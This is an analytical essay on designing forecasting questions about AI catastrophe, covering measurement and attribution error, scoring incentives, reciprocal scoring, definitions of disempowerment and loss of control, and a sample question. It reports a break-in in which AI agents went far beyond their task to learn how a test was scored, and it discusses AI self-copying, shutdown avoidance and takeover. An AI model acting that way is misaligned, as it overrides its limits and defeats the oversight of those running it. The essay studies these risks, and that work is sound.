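An error of 20% is more realistic than 10% for a disaster that destroys records, and 40% is possible if most of the deaths occur where nobody kept records. A disaster that fell short of the threshold could also be wrongly counted as passing it. If it killed 9% of humanity, this would happen 13% of the time with a 10% error and 29% of the time with a 20% error.

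Few catastrophes would be this close to the threshold. If disaster sizes follow the tail exponents implied by the XPT's AI forecasts, only 10% to 13% of disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill less than 12%. With a 10% standard error, about 3% of all true catastrophes would get a false "no", and with a 20% error, 5% to 6% would. Disasters just below the threshold would produce almost as many false "yes" results, so the overall chance of a "yes" would hardly change.

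These figures assume that estimates are right on average. If they were 15% too low on average, for example because surveys missed households where everyone had died, a disaster that killed 11% of people would appear to have killed 9.35%. With a 10% random error as well, the estimate would fall below the threshold about three times in four.

A cautious judge could make wrong "no" verdicts even more common. If the judge says "yes" only when the whole 95% interval lies above 10%, then with a 10% standard error the estimate would have to be at least 12.4%. A disaster that truly killed 11% would produce an estimate that high only about one time in ten.

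### Errors about the cause

LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 4.2% from any cause and 2% from AI, which leaves 2.2% for other causes. Suppose that investigators miss a fifth of AI catastrophes and wrongly blame AI for a fifth of the others. The chance of a "yes" is then

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 2.2% = 1.6% + 0.44% = 2.04%.

The 2.04% chance of a "yes" verdict is almost the same as the chance of an AI catastrophe, but 22% of those verdicts, or 0.44 percentage points, would be wrong. There would also be a 0.4% chance of an AI catastrophe that resolved "no".

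The judge would be wrong in one in five of the futures where a catastrophe happened, but in only 0.84% of all possible futures, because most of them contain no catastrophe. A platform could therefore have an excellent record on such questions until the first catastrophe.

The balance between the two errors depends on how much of the total risk comes from AI. The next table applies the same error rates to other forecasts from earlier sections.

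| Forecast | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe | Chance of "yes" | Share of "yes" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by 2050 | 2% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 22% |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress, by 2100 | 2% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 37% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress, by 2100 | 10% | 15% | 9.0% | 11% |
| XPT superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 9.05% | 3.1% | 45% |
| AIRO models, by 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 11.2% | 12% |

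If the XPT superforecasters' numbers are right, almost half of the "yes" verdicts would be wrong, because many catastrophes would have other causes and investigators would mistakenly blame some of them on AI. If AI causes most catastrophes, the same investigators would wrongly blame AI for far fewer but would miss more that it did cause.

The error rate of a fifth is an assumption, and the real one could easily be higher. American intelligence agencies, for example, still disagree about how COVID-19 began. If judges did no better than a coin toss, LEAP's figures for 2050 would give a 2.1% chance of a "yes", and just over half of those verdicts would be wrong. A forecast that matched the rate of "yes" verdicts would therefore be no evidence that the judges could identify AI catastrophes.

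### Predicting the verdict

Scoring rules reward forecasters for predicting the verdict, whether or not it is correct. The Brier score, a common rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A lower score is better. If a forecaster enters q and the chance of a "yes" verdict is v, the expected score is

v(1 − q)² + (1 − v)q²,

which is lowest when q equals v.

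A forecaster who shared the XPT superforecasters' beliefs and expected the error rates above should therefore enter 3.1% instead of 2.13%. One who thought AI could never cause a catastrophe, but agreed with LEAP's experts about the other dangers, should still enter 0.44% for 2050. If investigators missed half of all AI catastrophes and never wrongly blamed AI, a forecaster who believed the risk was 2% should enter 1%.

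The incentive is weak for rare events. Entering 2.13% instead of 3.1% worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001. Many forecasters probably ignore how the judge might rule and enter their probability for the event itself. Readers of a published median usually can't tell how many forecasters did so.

#### When there is no verdict

Extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to judge the outcome, so the chance of annulment in the earlier formula becomes 100%. A forecaster who cares only about their score then does best by forecasting 0%, however worried they are.

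According to Astral Codex Ten, the XPT's organisers tried to get around this by paying mostly for other things, such as persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller events that might precede extinction, and accurate guesses about what other people would say. They also relied on people with good track records to answer honestly.

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be a less extreme case, since most forecasters and judges would probably survive. But the platform might shut down, and its prizes might be worth little in a ruined economy.

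### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring compares people's predictions with other people's forecasts instead of waiting for the question to resolve. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of another group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Organisers can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about 2100.

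In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why people might or might not respond with careful research. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. Each can answer zero without thinking, find 100 million in a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. If all three choose the same approach, none gains by changing alone, so they could all settle on zero.

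If Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always works hard, and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same number, the only way to win is to do the modelling. The second assumption is doubtful for AI risk, since experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of work in the XPT.

#### The experimental evidence

In the main test, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten outcomes for June 30, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery.

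On the main measure, where a lower number means a smaller error, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both had smaller errors than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group. People in these two groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

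The experiment shows that the method can motivate effort on questions about the coming month, but it provides no direct evidence about rare events decades away. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also notes that the set-up differed from true reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted the answers of a separate panel whose members were trying to predict real outcomes. In a tournament where everyone predicts everyone else, the forecasts aren't tied to real outcomes in this way.

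#### Weaknesses

A forecaster may do best by copying what others wrongly believe. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the risks that forecasters will be lazy, collude or ignore private information. They suggest using large teams to reduce the last risk. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%, so a forecaster who finds the article has reason to use it. Large teams help with facts that anyone could look up, but less with a judgement that rests on years of experience with AI systems.

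In the XPT, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower forecasts of catastrophe and extinction. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Familiarity could explain this advantage, since superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts with one another. The link between higher scores and lower forecasts therefore may not mean that better forecasters were less worried.

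The participants most worried about AI would also have lost points for overestimating how worried others were, even if they were right about AI. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, so they propose using the method alongside questions that will resolve soon.

### Short-range indicator questions

Researchers can use questions with early deadlines to find out whose forecasts to trust. By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Experts had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

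The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and forecasts of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, because the 38 questions also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. Neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says distinguishing skill from luck takes on the order of 100 questions, so 38 may be too few to show whether skill at short-range forecasting also applies to long-range risk.

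Forecasters can also look for early events that should change their estimates of the long-term risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that to 11%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to 1%, because 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. A good indicator has to be reasonably likely as well as informative. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly increase fears of human extinction but is too unlikely to make a useful question. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely change anyone's estimate.

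To find better indicators, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Their panel of eight superforecasters rated these questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Because only eight people answered, the size of that advantage is very uncertain. The ratings also reflect how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they will change them.

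The second most informative question is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Another strong indicator in the Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried and sceptical forecasters was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their minds.

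Indicator questions can be disputed too. One question from McCaslin and colleagues resolves "yes" if developers have to try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for instance by hacking. OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in by the time METR investigated. A judge would have to decide whether breaking into a company to learn how a test is scored counts as seeking power, and whether OpenAI deactivated the model because of the break-in.

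## Harms without mass death, and other ways to write the question

If AI systems took over every government but kept eight billion people alive and well fed, every question that counts only deaths would resolve "no". This might still be an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently lost control of their future.

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic way to regain it. People might still survive and even prosper. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this definition if people can still take them back.

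AI systems might disempower people by suddenly seizing power, or a few people might use AI to seize it. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes the second case as the political disempowerment of almost all humans. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes a paper in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that steady improvements in AI could disempower people without anyone seizing power. As machines became more competitive than people at work, decision-making and art, people would slowly lose the influence those roles had given them.

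### Attempts to define disempowerment

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with worried and sceptical forecasters, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population below 1 million.

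Nobody could check whether the definition's exact numbers had been met, because a judge in 2100 would have to predict the next million years, which is harder than the original forecast. The definition also misses most kinds of disempowerment. Its economic threshold is about 1% of 2022 world output, so a rich dictatorship would never fall below it.

The organisers had wanted something broader, but Josh Rosenberg, posting as Jhrosenberg in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, explained that they had "struggled to get satisfying resolution criteria" for an unrecoverable dystopia, even after interviewing experts. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt suggested a test for takeover. AI systems would have to be in control, and either nobody had intended them as successors or they were intended successors whose goals had turned out badly wrong. To apply the second condition, a judge would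 ask whether the people who appointed the AI systems would regret it. Those people might be dead by then, or the AI systems might have persuaded them that all was well.

The project also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. These included the population falling below half its 2023 level, and people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10. The wider set brought the two groups much closer together:

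| AI outcome by 2100 | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes | 7.6% | 35% |

The concerned group's forecast less than doubled, while the sceptics' became about 63 times higher. The sceptics gave about a 1 in 13 chance to one of the wider set of bad outcomes, nearly all of it for outcomes that humanity would survive. Someone who saw only the first row could wrongly conclude that they thought AI was almost harmless. Over the next thousand years, the groups' forecasts for the wider set were 30% and 40%.

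Life ratings are measurable, but they are a poor test of disempowerment because people without power can be content. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about power more directly, by having participants give the year in which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a displacement would necessarily be bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover might not match people's ideas of good and bad futures.

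The institute's AIRO dashboard now includes forecasts of AI-enabled human disempowerment alongside those of mass death. Other surveys combine the two outcomes in one question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 AI models a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 researchers, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

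The question has no deadline and no test for disempowerment. An answer of 10% could cover extinction, a bloodless takeover or a combination of the two. The models' close agreement doesn't make their figure more reliable, since they probably learned from many of the same texts. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of their explanations.

#### Loss of control

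In Kauk's study, 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely primary cause. But definitions of loss of control differ. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares those in laws, official reports and research papers. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, requires that people have "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily require this. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers an AI system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

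The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control under the senators' definition, because the agents went far beyond their task. It would not count under the Singapore definition, because Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and OpenAI deactivated the main model. A forecast for "loss of control by 2030" could therefore be nearly 100% or very low, depending on the definition.

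Stix and colleagues propose a scale for loss of control based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as extinction. They give no probabilities, and leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates AI systems gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. A question about loss of control needs to specify whether it is about an AI system's behaviour or how much power people still have.

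#### Dictatorship

Researchers already measure dictatorship every year. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. LEAP instead used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

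This question is easy to resolve, as long as the index still exists and its publisher can work freely. But it doesn't require AI to have caused the change, and its resolution can't establish that a dictatorship will last. According to V-Dem, the level of democracy experienced by the average person has returned to where it was in 1978, after decades of gains, so an index reading taken at the peak would have been a poor guide to whether those gains would last.

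### Rigour and relevance

Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly and unambiguously may reveal little about existential risk, and the most important questions may take decades to resolve or have no clear answer.

McCaslin and colleagues' panel rated a question about AI restricting people's lives as highly informative. The version on Manifold, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, resolves "yes" if any one of five tests is met. One test is met if AI systems stop 5% of adult citizens from voting in a democracy's national election, and another if they restrict more than 3% of a country's residents from travelling for three months. The market stood at 34% after very little trading.

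A commenter objected that most people would understand "administrative disempowerment" as AI taking over a national government, which the question's tests do not require. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–2020 over possible financial crime, according to the question. If each belonged to a different person, that was about 1.2% of the population. If AI fraud checks had blocked those people's savings for a year, the question could have resolved "yes" even with human managers fully in charge of the banks.

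Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio of questions with different strengths, including clusters of early-warning signs. Each sign should be closely related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to the others, so that each adds information. A cluster for disempowerment might combine LEAP's count of dictatorships with the share of income that goes to workers and the number of government decisions that no person reviews. All three could be measured, but each could change for reasons unrelated to AI.

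They also suggest "shadowing", pairing every distant question with a version that uses reciprocal scoring. This version gives people a reason to think carefully about a vague outcome such as dystopia, but it can't show whether dystopia has arrived.

### Alternative designs

#### A ladder of thresholds

Organisers could ask about the deaths of 1%, 3% and 10% of humanity, instead of 10% alone. Forecasters would then show how quickly they think the risk falls as the death toll rises. The lower thresholds would also capture slower disasters. If the world's death rate doubled for forty years, excess deaths in each five-year period would be about 4% of the population, enough to meet the 1% and 3% thresholds.

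Measurement errors would also matter less. With a standard error of 20%, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 times the estimate. If levels are spaced by a factor of three, at most one can fall inside that interval, so the verdicts on the others would be clear. The main drawback is extra work for forecasters, who may also give inconsistent answers. A ladder doesn't help with attribution, because one dispute about AI's role could affect every level.

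#### A stated source and margin

Question writers can name the organisation whose estimate of excess deaths will decide the result, and specify that the question will be annulled if the estimate is too close to the threshold. Suppose any estimate between 8% and 12% of humanity leads to annulment. If a disaster killed 12% and the estimate's standard error was 20%, the chance of a wrong "no" would fall from 20% to about 5%. But there would be a 45% chance that the question was annulled, even though about a billion people had died.

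#### Any cause first, then AI's share

Organisers can first ask whether a catastrophe will happen, whatever the cause, and then ask about AI's part in it, as the Metaculus Ragnarök series already does. Disputes about AI's role don't affect the first question, because it needs only a death toll. But the second question can be settled only if a catastrophe happens. If LEAP's forecast of a 4.2% chance of any catastrophe by 2050 is right, there is a 95.8% chance that the second question will never be answered, so forecasters have little incentive to work hard on it.

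#### A panel that gives a probability

In the 2023 project, AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. If exactly eight of ten members believed this, the question would resolve "no". The organisers could instead resolve it to the panel's median probability. Forecasters would then do best to enter the median they expected the panel to give.

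This keeps a small disagreement from completely reversing the result, but the result still depends on who is on the panel. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted half the members to be global health researchers and half to be researchers on humanity's long-term future, all from the staff the project's funder employed at the time. A member who was 30 in 2023 would be 107 in 2100, so a question with a distant deadline also needs a way to choose replacements.

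#### Deaths or damage

A rule that accepts either deaths or economic damage can include a cyberattack that ruins a country without killing many people. Its weakness is that it has to equate deaths with a sum of money, and that sum can vary between questions. One question in the 2023 project equated 10,000 deaths with $10 billion in damage, while another equated them with $1 billion. In May, after the project had started, the organisers had to clarify that a fall in a company's market value didn't count as damage. The rule is also little use for disempowerment, since an economy run by AI might grow quickly.

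### A model question

The following question combines several of these designs. It has two parts:

1. In any period of up to five years that begins before 2051, will excess deaths worldwide reach 1%, 3% or 10% of the population? Forecasters give a probability for each level.
2. For each level that doesn't resolve "no", would the toll have stayed below it if people or ordinary software had done the work of the AI systems involved?

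The fine print is:

- Population: the UN's estimate for the day the period begins.
- Excess deaths: deaths from all causes minus those in the last UN projection published before the period begins. Births that never happened don't count.
- Deadline: at least a tenth of the deaths needed must occur before 2051. This excludes a pandemic that begins in 2054.
- Source: WHO's estimate as it stands five years after the period ends. If there is none, the judge uses the median estimate from three research institutes on different continents, which the organisers name in advance.
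- Uncertain tolls: part 1 resolves to the probability that the toll reached the level. The judge uses the source's standard error or 20% of the toll, whichever is larger, and rounds results above 99% to "yes" and below 1% to "no".
- AI systems: programs that learned how to do their task from data. All other programs are ordinary software.
- Judges: nine people from at least five countries, with named deputies and no financial interest in an AI developer. Part 2 resolves to their median probability.
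- No verdict: the question goes unscored if no source publishes an estimate or fewer than five judges or deputies can serve.

Multiplying the two results gives the probability that AI caused a catastrophe of each size. Part 2 replaces only the AI systems involved, because removing all recent AI would make the rule too broad. One participant in the 2023 project wrote that, with AI so widely used, it was hard to think of a disaster other than an asteroid strike that would kill 60% of humanity and not have a major AI component.

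### Three test cases

The Black Death requires some changes, since the UN and WHO have no figures for it. Suppose the judge uses the lower estimate of European mortality (38.75%), adds 10 million deaths elsewhere and assumes a world population of 400 million. Under these assumptions, about 9.2% of humanity died in the worst five years. Because historians disagree widely, a standard error of 30% seems more reasonable than 20%.

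WHO's latest estimate for COVID-19 is 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, or about 0.28% of humanity. In the hypothetical war that follows a false AI warning, 12% of humanity dies. Suppose the nine judges put the probability that AI made the difference at 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives a median of 80%.

| | Black Death | COVID-19 | False-warning war |
|---|---|---|---|
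| Excess deaths reach 1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Excess deaths reach 3% | 99% | No | Yes |
| Excess deaths reach 10% | 39% | No | 80% |
| AI made the difference at 10% | No | Not asked | 80% |
| AI catastrophe at 10% | No | No | 64% |

COVID-19 is the easiest case to resolve. Estimates of its death toll differ by millions, but all are far below 1% of humanity, and nobody has to settle where the virus came from. A threshold of 0.3% would have been much harder, and would have resolved at a little under 40%.

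The war resolves at 64%, which reflects doubt about both the toll and the cause. It would have resolved "no" under the 2023 project's rule, because only seven of the nine judges (78%) think AI probably made the difference.

### Where the model question fails

The choice of source can still decide the result. If the judge used Benedictow's 60% mortality for Europe and changed nothing else, the Black Death would resolve at 78% instead of 39% for the highest level. Naming a source in advance prevents an argument after the disaster, but that source may be wrong.

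The judges in the war example have a similar problem. They may agree on everything the warning system did but disagree about whether human analysts would have made the same mistake. Taking the median of their estimates produces a single number but doesn't resolve that disagreement, and replacing one judge could move the median from 80% to 70%.

These detailed rules also have drawbacks. In the 2023 project, the organisers recommended about ten minutes for most forecasts. Many people would spend much of that time reading the rules, or would skip them and answer a simpler question of their own. Forecasters might also wait a long time for a score, because a period that began in December 2050 could end in December 2055, and WHO's estimate would not become final until the end of 2060.

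The model question resolves "no" at every level if AI takes power without killing anyone. Organisers could add a companion question, such as whether a national government will order an AI system removed from public administration and fail to get it out within a year. Court orders and official records could settle that fairly clearly, and it would test whether people could take back control. But it would work only if a government tried to remove a system. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, officials might depend on AI so heavily that none ever gave the order, and the question would resolve "no" every year.
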